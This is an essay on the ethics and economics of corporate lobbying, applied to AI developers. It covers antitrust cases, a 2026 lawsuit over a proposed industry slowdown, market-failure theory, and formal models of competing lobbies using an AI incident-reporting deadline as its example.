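If a company calls for regulation in public and fights it in private, as Social Europe alleged of several companies in 2023, it misleads citizens about who is responsible for the result. This deceit is wrong even if the company sincerely believes the regulation is bad.

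Motive also affects how far an official should trust a claim that the official can't check, but sincerity is a poor guide to whether the claim is true. A lobbyist who believes a convenient falsehood will repeat it without hesitation, and may well be more persuasive than a liar. An official who considered only the lobbyist's honesty would be satisfied and still be wrong about the reporting deadline, so the logs of past incidents would be more useful evidence.

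## Whether companies have a right to lobby, and what limits it

Premise 2 is that anyone affected by a rule, including a company, may lobby for the rule they prefer. American and European law largely accept this. The moral case is less settled, because a company has no vote and its owners may never have agreed to its political positions.

### The right to petition

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the right of the people" to petition the government. The amendment does not mention companies, but American courts apply the right to them, as they do to unions and charities. The right covers only asking, so officials are free to ignore the request. Congress may also require lobbyists to disclose who pays them, as the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Harriss* (1954).

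The right is harder to apply when competitors lobby together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint request by rivals for a law that hurts another competitor might seem to be one. The Supreme Court considered this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), which arose from the same contest between railways and trucks that Stigler studied. A group of railways had hired a publicity firm to turn the public and officials against truckers, and had persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The firm made much of its material look like the work of independent groups. The Court unanimously ruled for the railways, holding that the Sherman Act does not apply to joint attempts to influence government, even if the companies want to ruin a competitor and even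 if they deceive the public.

Four years later, in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, the Court applied the same rule to lobbying of executive officials. Large coal companies and the miners' union had allegedly pressed the Secretary of Labor to make firms selling coal to a federal power agency pay a minimum wage too high for small mines to afford. The Court held that this lobbying was lawful, although it was a textbook example of raising rivals' costs. The union had also allegedly agreed with the large companies to impose their wage scale on the small ones directly. The Court did not extend the same protection to that private agreement, although it served the same purpose.

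The rule that came out of these cases, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, has an exception for "sham" petitioning. It covers, for example, a company that files hopeless objections to a competitor's licence just to run up the competitor's legal costs. Such a company wants to harm its competitor through the process itself, whatever the government decides, whereas the railways wanted the veto they asked for. For lawsuits, the Court has required proof that the claim was objectively baseless before it considers the company's motive.

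*Citizens United* (2010) concerned election spending. A conservative non-profit corporation wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government may not ban independent political spending just because the spender is a corporation. It left in place the ban on corporate gifts to candidates, and eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure requirements. Companies could lobby long before this decision, but it also allowed them to spend their own money on independent campaigns for or against the officials they lobby.

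European law is more explicit about companies' right to petition. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives the right to petition the European Parliament to any "natural or legal person" based in a member state, and legal persons include companies. The EU treaties also require the European Commission to consult the parties concerned by its proposals. Political donations by companies are more restricted. France has banned company donations to parties and candidates since 1995, and a company may give a European-level political party no more than €18,000 a year. Germany is an exception and does not cap corporate donations.

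In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, narrowly upheld a British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. The majority accepted that wealthy groups might otherwise distort public debate, a reason the US Supreme Court had rejected three years earlier. So a democracy can give companies a right to be consulted without giving them a right to spend money on elections.

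### The suit over slowing AI down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to at once, whatever its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments.

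Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were legally difficult. He wrote that the government would not have to join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

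On September 18, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which made the subscriptions worth less. As Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs objected to a collective decision to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also cited a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

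The plaintiffs had no leaked emails or inside witnesses. They wrote that the companies had "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" the agreement (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They did not claim that the safety concerns were fake. They treated Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. By early October the court had not certified the case as a class action (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

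### Where petitioning ends

Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's support for a federal framework were both petitions. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, neither could violate antitrust law by itself, even if both men secretly hoped to hold back a competitor. The plaintiffs seem to have conceded this when they said companies may ask for an exemption.

The weeks of joint work are harder to classify. Competitors who talk to each other are not petitioning just because they also talk to Congress, even if their purpose is good. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a private association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its safety code. Many governments routinely copied that code into law, but the Supreme Court still refused to treat the vote as petitioning. A safety standard that AI developers write among themselves would probably not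 count as petitioning either, even if they expected California to adopt it later.

The right to petition also would not protect AI developers who agreed to stop work until Congress passed a law. Lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants once refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that their boycott was illegal price-fixing, even though they were trying to influence a government.

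The case depends mostly on what the companies actually agreed to do. If engineers from OpenAI and Google compared methods for detecting deceptive models, they restricted nobody's output. If they agreed on how much better the next models would be, or when to release them, that is much closer to what the plaintiffs allege. The companies may also have agreed on nothing, since four chief executives can praise the same essay and each decide separately what to do about it. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour, without facts that suggest an actual agreement, is not enough for such a case to proceed. Lehane's remark therefore probably helps the plaintiffs more than the essay does, though "working with" a rival could mean many things.

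Using the waiver request as evidence is troubling. *Pennington* lets a judge admit evidence of lobbying that helps show the purpose of other conduct, so the plaintiffs may be allowed to do this. But a company that asks in public whether a plan is legal gives officials and critics a chance to stop it. If asking counts heavily against the company in court, the next company with such a plan has a reason not to ask.

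### The case for and against a waiver

A company may be entitled to ask for an antitrust waiver that the government ought to refuse. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request "a ruse". Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies, though other senators had tried to add one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). It is also unclear how broad an exemption the industry wants. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver for conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

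The leader in a race can gain from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but observed that Anthropic was winning that competition when Amodei proposed to slow it. If every developer has to improve at the same rate, the leader keeps its lead. The same rule might also prevent a disaster, and the request alone is not enough to tell which effect would be larger.

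Antitrust courts are badly placed to weigh the two effects. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether this was true, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can make exceptions.

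In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert raised this case as an objection to letting agencies weigh safety gains against lost competition. Most of the contributors opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One recalled that industries had often presented anticompetitive standards as safety measures. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thought that existing law left developers more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver implied. Because the Chamber is a business lobby, its contributors' reluctance to support an exemption that would favour business is somewhat more persuasive than the same view from a critic of the industry.

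A review letter would suit the comparison of test methods, but it would suit a limit on the pace of progress much less well, because officials would be approving a private agreement that binds the public without a vote. Amodei's next proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, avoided most of this difficulty. It outlined legislation with five elements, including audits and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds its own successors without restraint. Amodei paired it with steps that Anthropic was taking alone. The plaintiffs in September had said they did not oppose either asking for a law or acting alone.

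### Where a company's moral right might come from

The railways' campaign against truckers was legal but dishonest, so a company can act badly even when it has a legal right to lobby. Néron (2015), in *Rethinking the Ethics of Corporate Political Activities in a Post-Citizens United Era*, starts by presuming that corporate political activity is legitimate and then looks for reasons to limit it. One source of this presumption is freedom of association. People may speak and may form groups to speak for them, so a company that lobbies is exercising its members' rights on their behalf.

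This fits a campaigning charity better than a company. People join an environmental group because of its politics, and they can leave if its politics change. Most people buy shares for the return, often through a pension fund that picks the companies, and take a job for the salary. Shareholders can hardly authorise a campaign they don't know about, and Social Science Space's *The Ethics of Corporate Political Spending* (2013) quotes an opinion article complaining that the largest public companies in America could spend money on politics "without the owners' knowledge".

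Defenders can reply that owners delegate many decisions to managers without voting on each one, including some they would dislike. Shareholders hire managers to do things like fight a ruinous tax. That seems right for a narrow matter such as the tax treatment of data centres. It is less convincing when the company takes a position on how fast a society should develop AI, because the shareholders also have to live in that society and may disagree about it. Anthropic has a somewhat better answer than most companies, since it is a public benefit corporation with a stated mission and its early investors knew what they were funding. But investors cannot tell from a mission to make AI safe whether the company will support a particular bill.

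Silencing the company would also leave its members free to speak, so its lobbying does not give a voice to people who would otherwise have none. The senior employees who signed the July 2026 statement did so under their own names. Néron cites research by the political scientist Adam Bonica showing that at least 83 percent of executives and directors of Fortune 500 companies had made political donations.

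The philosopher Miguel Alzola takes the objection furthest, arguing that corporate political spending is wrong whatever its effects on policy, because it violates consent and political equality. He argues that companies that take advantage of permissive rules help undermine democracy in society and inside the firm. In principle, a company could remedy the lack of consent by publishing its political budget, letting shareholders vote on it and giving staff a say. Any remaining objection would have to be about unequal influence, which a shareholder vote might make worse because the largest owners have the most votes.

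A right to lobby could instead be based on listeners' interest in hearing what companies have to say. The Supreme Court used this argument in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) to strike down a Massachusetts law that barred companies from spending money to influence most referendums. The majority reasoned that speech can inform the public whoever the speaker is. A legislator deciding whether 72 hours is long enough to investigate an AI incident would want to hear from people who have investigated such incidents. Silencing them would deprive the legislator and voters of information, even if the company had no rights of its own.

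The listeners' interest in information seems a better basis for a right to lobby than the members' rights, though it supports less. It covers explanations, data and draft clauses, but gives little support to threats or to an advertisement repeated many times, because neither tells listeners much. It also weighs against secrecy, since a private memo informs one official but not the voters, who are listeners too.

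Another argument is that the public benefits when companies pursue profit in the market, so companies may also pursue profit when they lobby. On a stronger version, they have a duty to their shareholders, staff and customers to lobby. The philosopher David Silver rejects what he calls the financial interest principle, the idea that a company should enter politics whenever doing so is profitable. He works from contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People living near a chemical plant, for example, could reasonably reject the financial interest principle, since it would let the plant's owners campaign for weaker safety rules simply because accidents cost them less than safety valves.

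It is harder to reject every form of corporate lobbying. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, has argued that society lets companies pursue profit in the market on the understanding that they stay out of politics. Néron answers that it would be "ludicrous" to write complicated regulations without extensive advice from the organisations that must follow them. For example, if a plant's owners know that a proposed valve fails in cold weather, the neighbours need them to say so.

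### The market failures approach

Néron's own position draws on the philosopher Joseph Heath, who asked why society tolerates behaviour in business that would be unpleasant elsewhere. A company that cuts its prices may put a competitor's staff out of work, and nobody expects it to apologise. Heath answered that competition tends to produce efficient results, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. The permission to compete depends on those results, so it does not cover profits from market failures, where competition stops producing them. Examples include pollution that harms outsiders, defects that buyers can't detect, and monopoly.

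Néron's example of a market failure is olive oil. Few buyers can tell pure oil from oil mixed with soybean or hazelnut, so a dishonest producer can undercut an honest one. On Heath's approach, the dishonest producer does wrong even where there are too few inspectors to catch anyone. Néron extends this approach to politics, arguing that if a company may not exploit a market failure, it also may not lobby to create one or to stop the government from correcting one. Such lobbying may do more damage than the original misconduct, because a bad rule affects the whole industry.

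He borrows an example from the economist and theologian Daniel Finn to distinguish trying to win under the rules from changing the rules in order to win. In it, universities in the northern United States ask the college sports association to require all ice hockey teams to practise outdoors on natural ice. The northern teams would win more games, but by spoiling the competition.

The approach allows some lobbying, and sometimes requires it. Olive oil producers, for example, should help officials design better tests and labels. The Global Climate Coalition, a group of mostly American oil, coal and car businesses, attacked climate scientists and fought limits on greenhouse gases. Under this approach, this was wrong because its members were protecting their freedom to leave the costs of emissions to others.

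Heath himself admits that the approach's implications look almost utopian compared with current practice. Another philosopher, Peter Jaworski, points out that governments fail too, so a rule meant to correct a market failure may make things worse. The approach also offers little guidance on issues other than efficiency. Google and Apple funded opposition to a 2008 California ballot measure against same-sex marriage, and Néron can say only that this was permissible and can't explain very well why.

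Heath's approach gives reasons both for and against the antitrust waiver. When developers in a race skip safety tests, outsiders bear the risk, and an agreement that ends the race reduces this market failure. But the agreement creates another if it gives the developers power over price and quality. On Heath's view, a developer may ask the state to resolve this conflict, but would have a weak justification for resolving it privately with its competitors.

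### A developer that opposes liability

Liability for harm to third parties is a good test because those people bought nothing from the developer and agreed to nothing. Suppose a developer could spend another month testing a model. The month would cost it $20 million in lost profit, and would cut the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. If the accident would do $5 billion of damage to outsiders, the expected damage falls by $40 million, so the extra month of testing is worth doing.

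If the developer is liable for the damage, it will spend $20 million on the test to avoid an expected $40 million loss, but without liability the test saves it nothing. A developer that lobbies against liability here is trying to keep making strangers bear the damage caused by its haste. Under Heath's approach, that is about as clearly wrong as the oil companies' conduct.

The answer can change with the details. Suppose the delay also costs the model's users $30 million in benefits that the developer can't charge them for. The test now costs society $50 million to prevent $40 million of damage, yet a fully liable developer would still run it, because it doesn't bear the users' loss. The developer could then oppose full liability without asking anyone to subsidise its carelessness. Or suppose the developer would go bankrupt after paying the first $1 billion. The test would then save it only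 $8 million, so it would skip the test despite the law, and the better remedy might be compulsory insurance or a testing requirement.

The developer would most likely supply all of these numbers. It will tend to notice the users' $30 million before the strangers' $40 million, perhaps in perfectly good faith. Outsiders can instead look at what the developer proposes in place of a liability clause it opposes. If it says the clause is badly drafted and suggests another way to make itself pay, it is treating the harm as its own problem. A developer that opposes each liability bill in turn and never proposes another is probably protecting the externality, whatever its reasons. Anthropic's 2024 proposal on SB 1047 does reasonably well by this standard, because the company offered to accept liability after a catastrophe in exchange for weaker enforcement beforehand.

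### What a lobbying company owes

These theories give different reasons why companies may lobby, but most lead to similar limits. If the right depends on informing listeners, it doesn't protect false information. Heath's approach rules this out too, because giving officials false information exploits their inability to check it. Néron adds that most corporate speech should count as commercial speech, which would hold a company's claims about regulation to the same standard of truth as its advertisements.

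The members' argument requires companies to disclose their lobbying, since owners and staff can't authorise campaigns they have never heard of. So does voters' interest in knowing who is talking to their representatives. The duty to be truthful also requires a company to be consistent in what it tells the public and officials. Bribery and intimidation are wrong on any of these accounts, because they give an official a reason to agree that has nothing to do with whether the company is right.

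Intimidation is the hardest to define. A company may say it will leave if a bill passes. If the bill would make its business there impossible, this may be a useful warning. If the company would stay anyway, it is lying. If it could stay profitably but would leave to punish the legislators, it is making a threat in the full sense.

OpenAI sought lighter rules when it lobbied on the EU AI Act. In September 2022 it argued in a paper sent to EU officials that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. The public learned of the paper in June 2023, when Time magazine published it after a freedom of information request. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. OpenAI could believe both things, because Altman was talking about systems above some threshold of capability,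 and GPT-3 was by then three years old. It did less well on disclosure, because Europeans who heard Altman call for regulation could not yet read the paper and compare the two.

Altman also told reporters in London in May 2023 that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. The first remark was conditional and could have been an honest warning about a draft that was still changing. His quick retreat suggests he had overstated the danger, so he was more at fault for inaccuracy than for intimidation. But officials who heard only the first remark had some reason to feel threatened.

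Anthropic's draft federal bill of 2026 is a case on the other side of the debate. Nobody has reported a bribe or a threat, and sharing a private draft is an ordinary way to lobby. Its weakness was also disclosure, since the text became public only through a leak. Whether the company was consistent is harder to judge. In September Amodei said publicly that the industry must slow down, but in October the company was still showing lawmakers a draft that let the government block a model only in extreme cases. The draft's proposals dated from June, before the hacking incident at OpenAI that Amodei cited as one of his reasons for a slowdown, so it may have been out of date. A company that changes its position in public should also tell the lawmakers who are reading its old draft. Amodei's published outline in November gave them, and the public, the updated position.

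## Whether rival lobbies balance one another

Premise 3 is that rival lobbies and officials' own judgement keep any one lobby from distorting policy. If it is true, the companies' motives matter much less, because a rival lobby would oppose any developer that asked for a selfish rule, and neither would get much of what it wanted.

### From Madison to the pluralists

The idea that rival interests balance one another is older than the lobbying profession. In *The Federalist 10* (1787), James Madison tried to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution by arguing that it would control factions. He defined a faction as a group united by a passion or interest that conflicts with other citizens' rights or the good of the community. He thought a free country could not eliminate factions, and he did not expect wise leaders to reconcile them, because "Enlightened statesmen will not always be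 at the helm". He argued instead that a large republic would contain so many interests that no single one was likely to command a majority, and that if one did, its members would have trouble finding each other and acting together.

Madison was mostly worried about majorities. He thought a minority faction could "clog the administration" but the majority would vote it down. An AI company is a minority faction, so by his account the vote should restrain it, but that only works if voters notice what the company is asking for. Few people will choose a senator based on the deadline for reporting AI incidents. The difficulty of acting together, which Madison welcomed as a check on oppressive majorities, also makes it harder for a majority to defend itself.

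In the twentieth century, political scientists developed pluralism into a general account of how government works. Arthur Bentley's *The Process of Government* (1908) described politics as groups pressing against one another. In *The Governmental Process* (1951), David Truman argued that the result might be stable because people tend to organise when a change hurts them, and officials who know this take account of "potential groups" that do not exist yet. Robert Dahl studied New Haven, Connecticut, for *Who Governs?* (1961) and found that different people influenced redevelopment, schools and party nominations, and that no single elite controlled all three.

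E. E. Schattschneider objected in 1960 that some people were much better represented than others, writing that the chorus in the pluralists' heaven had "a strong upper-class accent". *The Unheavenly Chorus* (2012), by Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady, takes its title from this line. It found deep and persistent class inequality in Americans' political voice, according to California State University's *The Institutional Context of American Politics*.

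Unequal voice does not prove that policy is bad, since well-off people sometimes campaign for things that help everyone. Truman could also reply that people who stay quiet may have no serious complaints, and would organise if they did.

### Why the losers may not organise

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives a reason to doubt that rival lobbies balance one another. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to one AI company and costs 300 million people $1 each, a net loss to society of $200 million. The company would spend up to $100 million to get the rule, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon opposing it to save a dollar, and most people would never learn that they had lost one.

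The small size of each loss discourages people from opposing the rule, and so does the chance to let others pay for the campaign, even if all 300 million people agree that the rule is bad. Suppose a $3 million campaign would certainly defeat it. If everyone gave one cent, everyone would save a dollar. But one person's cent makes no difference to whether the campaign succeeds, and someone who gives nothing saves the same dollar if it does.

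*Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) models how lopsided such a contest can be. Two groups compete over a decision. Each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and each member decides alone how much to give. The result depends on what the decision is worth to a single member of each group, not on how many members each group has. If the decision is worth V to a company and v to each citizen on the other side, the company wins with probability V/(V + v), and the two sides together spend Vv/(V + v).

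If the company has $100 million at stake (V) and one person opposing it has $1 at stake (v), the company loses about once in 100 million contests, and the two sides spend a total of about $1. If the 300 million people could act as one, with $300 million at stake, they would win three times out of four, and the two sides would spend a total of $75 million. When an issue attracts little lobbying money, the reason may be that one side didn't lobby.

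Olson knew that some large groups do organise. A union may be able to make dues compulsory, and a professional association can offer its members insurance or a journal that outsiders don't get. His theory is less able to explain environmental groups and AI safety groups, whose supporters could enjoy any success without paying for it. Conviction and rich donors seem to sustain these groups. But donors choose the causes they care about, which may not be those where the public loses most. *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying* (Woll, 2019) describes a general consensus, after a century of study, that companies can promote their interests much more easily than fragmented or poorer groups can.

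### Becker's case for competition

The economist Gary Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, was more hopeful. In his model, one group wants a subsidy, another would pay for it through taxes, and both spend money on political pressure. Taxes and subsidies usually waste something, which economists call deadweight cost. A tax discourages some useful work or trade, so taxpayers lose more than the government collects. Subsidy recipients gain less than the government pays out because they change what they do to qualify.

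Suppose a $100 million subsidy costs taxpayers $110 million and leaves the industry $95 million better off. The taxpayers have only slightly more at stake than the industry. If a more wasteful subsidy costs them $200 million and benefits the industry by only $60 million, they have more than three times as much at stake. As waste rises, taxpayers lobby harder and the industry lobbies less, so the most wasteful policies are the most likely to fail. A policy that corrects a market failure has an advantage because its winners gain more than its losers lose.

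This supports a modest version of premise 3. Competition between lobbies doesn't have to be fair to eliminate very wasteful policies, and a powerful group that still wins has to do so with fairly little waste.

However, Olson's rule costs the public $300 million to give a company $100 million, so it is the kind of policy that competition between lobbies should eliminate, by Becker's reasoning. It survives because the public doesn't lobby against it. Hillman and Ursprung cite a 2003 article by the economist Toke Aidt, who showed that Becker's reasoning works only if every group is organised and active. Taxpayers have an incentive to stay passive, and Aidt found that this incentive was strongest where the waste was greatest.

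Waste can even help a policy survive if it makes the policy harder to notice. Hillman and Ursprung cite the economist Gordon Tullock's example of politicians who want to reward bus drivers. Voters would notice a large pay rise, but they are less likely to notice if the city runs nearly empty buses on unprofitable routes, which creates demand for drivers but also wastes money on fuel and vehicles.

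Becker's conclusion also leaves out what the groups spend on pressure, although he wrote in 1985 that a proper measure of efficiency should subtract it. If two industries each hire a hundred lobbyists and cancel each other out, policy doesn't change, but two hundred capable people could have done other work.

### A model of competing offers

In *Protection for Sale* (1992), Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman modelled the bargain between lobbies and government more explicitly. They wrote about tariffs, but the same reasoning applies to other policies.

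Each organised group tells the government how much it would contribute under each possible policy. The government then picks the policy that maximises total contributions plus *a* times total welfare, where *a* is how much the government values a dollar of public welfare relative to a dollar of contributions. A lobby can get the government to do $1 million of net harm for $1 million if *a* is 1, or for $10 million if *a* is 10.

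The model also assumes that an organised group's contributions rise and fall one for one with its members' welfare. If a policy change is worth $2 million to them, the group offers $2 million more for it. *Is Protection Really for Sale?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2008) explains that the government therefore behaves as if it were maximising everyone's welfare with extra weight on organised groups. An organised group has weight 1 + *a* and an unorganised one has weight *a*.

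Suppose AI developers want 10 days to report an incident, and the people a delay could harm want immediate reporting (0 days). Each side's loss, in millions of dollars, is the square of the difference in days between the actual deadline and the one it wants. With a 5-day deadline, each side loses $25 million. Their combined loss of $50 million is the lowest possible, so 5 days is the best policy.

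Now suppose only the developers are organised and *a* is 1. The developers count with weight 2 and the others with weight 1, so the government chooses the deadline x that minimises 2(10 − x)² + x². This requires 4(10 − x) = 2x, which gives 6.67 days. For any *a*, the deadline is 10(1 + *a*)/(1 + 2*a*) days.

The developers' loss falls from $25 million to $11.1 million, while the other side's rises to $44.4 million. Society as a whole is $5.6 million worse off, and the developers have to contribute that amount to get the government to accept the change. After paying, they are still $8.3 million better off than with a 5-day deadline.

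If the other side organises too, the government gives both sides weight 2 and the deadline returns to 5 days, but both have to keep paying to hold it there. Without the developers' offers, the government would move the deadline to 3.33 days, so they pay $8.3 million to keep it at 5. The other side pays the same amount to stop it from moving to 6.67.

| Who lobbies | Deadline | Developers' loss, with contributions | Other side's loss, with contributions |
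|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 days | $25.0m | $25.0m |
| Developers only | 6.67 days | $16.7m | $44.4m |
| Other side only | 3.33 days | $44.4m | $16.7m |
| Both | 5 days | $33.3m | $33.3m |

Each side loses less by lobbying, whatever the other side does, but both would be better off if neither lobbied. This is a prisoners' dilemma. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997), in *Common Agency and Coordination*, found the same problem when groups lobby for direct payments from the government. In that case the government captures all the gains, and the lobbies would agree not to lobby if they could commit to it in advance. The 2026 contest between AI-funded super PACs may work similarly, except that advertisers and consultants get much of the money.

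In the example, competition removes the distortion because the two sides are the only people affected. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), who test the *Protection for Sale* model, state the general condition for trade policy. Lobbying leaves free trade in place if every industry is organised and every citizen belongs to some lobby, because the lobbies' combined interests then match society's.

Anything less leaves some distortion. If the example included a third group, as large as the others, that also wanted immediate reporting but was not organised, the best deadline would be 3.33 days. With the first two groups lobbying against each other and *a* at 1, the government would choose 4 days. An observer who saw two strong lobbies opposing each other might conclude that they had balanced, although policy still favoured the developers.

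### How much governments care about welfare

Rival lobbies may be unnecessary if officials care enough about the public. If *a* is 10, developers lobbying unopposed would move the deadline only from 5 days to 5.24 days. Much of premise 3 therefore depends on the size of *a*, which economists have mostly estimated from trade policy.

Goldberg and Maggi estimated *a* from the import barriers other than tariffs, such as quotas, that the United States had in 1983. In their main estimate, the government gave welfare a weight of 0.986 and contributions a weight of 0.014, which makes *a* about 70. At that value, unopposed developers could move the deadline by less than an hour. The survey by Imai and colleagues lists other estimates of 41 for Australia, 85 for Turkey and, from another study of the United States, 3,175.

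These figures are hard to believe. A government with an *a* of 70 would demand $70 in contributions for every dollar of harm, yet, as Imai and colleagues point out, contributions are small compared with their effects on profits and welfare. The usual method infers *a* from which industries get protection, not from the size of contributions. Imai and colleagues knew of only one study that used contributions directly. That study, of foreign lobbying for tariff-free access to the American market, found that the government valued contributions about five times as much as welfare. That makes *a* about 0.2, and the deadline in the example would be 8.57 days.

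Economists may also have attributed low tariffs to governments' concern for the public when rival lobbies were offsetting each other. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2005), in *Lobbying Competition Over Trade Policy*, noted that other producers buy about half of manufacturing output. Steelmakers want a tariff on steel, but carmakers, who buy steel, do not. If their lobbying cancels out, the tariff will be low even under a government that would grant one in return for small contributions. When they allowed for this in data from more than 40 countries, their estimates of *a*, the weight a government puts on public welfare relative to contributions, fell in virtually every country.

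Their finding is probably the best support for premise 3 in this literature, because it suggests that opposing lobbies restrain each other. But it also lowers the estimate of how much officials would protect the public on their own, which is what matters when no opposing lobby exists.

Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga later estimated *a* for 54 countries in *What Governments Maximize and Why* (2009). It was 0.06 in Nepal and 0.16 in Bangladesh, above 10 almost only in rich countries, and above 50 only in places with almost no tariffs, such as Hong Kong and Singapore. Governments gave welfare more weight where more of the population was informed, and less where political advertising was more effective. If that pattern also holds across issues, *a* would be lower for AI than for most other issues in a rich country, since few voters can follow the details of an AI bill.

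The model may not be the right explanation for the trade data. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, simulated a simpler system with no political contributions, in which the government restricts imports that rise above a set level, but only organised industries ask it to. When they ran the standard test on this simulated data, the results were close to the published ones. The test therefore can't distinguish a government that sells protection from one that gives it to industries that ask, and organised industries do better under both.

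Nobody has a reliable figure for the total harm lobbying does. In *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2019) called fully measuring lobbying's welfare costs one of the most elusive open questions in the field. Separate studies examine what particular campaigns achieved.

### How few companies lobby

Even businesses do not meet the condition that every affected interest be organised, since most firms do not lobby at all. Egerod (2024), in *The Surprising Reason Most Firms Don't Lobby*, attributes this to a lack of information and argues that it gives more power to the firms that lobby.

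Cost is another reason. Matilde Bombardini adapted the Grossman-Helpman model to individual firms and found that only the largest take part in political activity, because it has fixed costs. Suppose a lobbying office costs $500,000 a year and a favourable rule would add 1 percent to a company's revenue. A company with sales of $1 billion would gain $10 million, so it opens the office. A company with sales of $20 million would gain only $200,000, so it doesn't, even if hundreds of similar companies want the same rule. Small companies can share the cost through a trade association, but they then face Olson's problem again, because a company that pays no dues also benefits from the rule.

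This imbalance may not be getting worse. *The Evolution of Firm Lobbying in American Politics* (2026) used about 180,000 instances of lobbying between 1999 and 2018 to compare individual firms with business associations. Firms' share of the activity remained stable, although most theories predicted that it would grow. However, the data end before AI developers began to lobby seriously, and firms could have a stable share and still hold a large, permanent advantage over people who have no lobby.

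In *Delegation and Lobbying*, Groll and O'Halloran (2025) modelled what happens when a regulated industry has no opponent. An agency proposes a rule, which the industry then tries to weaken through testimony, public campaigns or lawsuits. If the agency wants a rule of strictness A, the resulting strictness is A − β/2α, where β is how much the agency minds the pressure and α is how expensive the pressure is for the industry.

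Suppose A is 10 and α is 1. If β is 6, the final rule has a strictness of 7. If β is 20, the agency gives up in advance and proposes no effective regulation, and the industry spends nothing. The industry has more influence in the second case, but a record of lobbying expenses would not show it.

The same model contains a remedy that needs no rival lobby. If β is 6 and Congress wants a strictness of 7, it can delegate the decision to an agency that wants 10 and let the industry push the rule down to 7. But legislators would have to predict the industry's pressure fairly accurately, and in the model the industry can also offer them contributions while they write the law.

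### Where AI developers agree

Companies that compete in the market sometimes lobby together. Gawande and colleagues mention a 2006 dispute in which General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler joined Toyota, Honda and Nissan to oppose American duties on imported steel. Competition between the carmakers did nothing to restrain their lobbying on steel, so resistance had to come from the steelmakers, who were well organised.

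The reporting example shows why the number of lobbies matters so little. If two competing developers, each with half the stake, replaced the developers' group, both would want 10 days, and their offers would add up to what the single group would have offered. With *a* at 1 and nobody else organised, the deadline would still be 6.67 days. Each developer may try to leave the lobbying to the other, which would weaken the pressure somewhat. They can avoid this by paying a trade association to lobby for them.

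OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about preemption in 2025, but they have more in common on other issues. OpenAI and Google both asked the White House in 2025 to protect AI training on copyrighted works, and Anthropic and Meta defended the same practice in court. All of them need data centres and electricity. They agree less on liability, since Anthropic offered to accept some in 2024. Still, every developer would pay less under a law that capped damages.

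| Issue | Where developers stand | Organised opponents | Affected people who are mostly unorganised |
|---|---|---|---|
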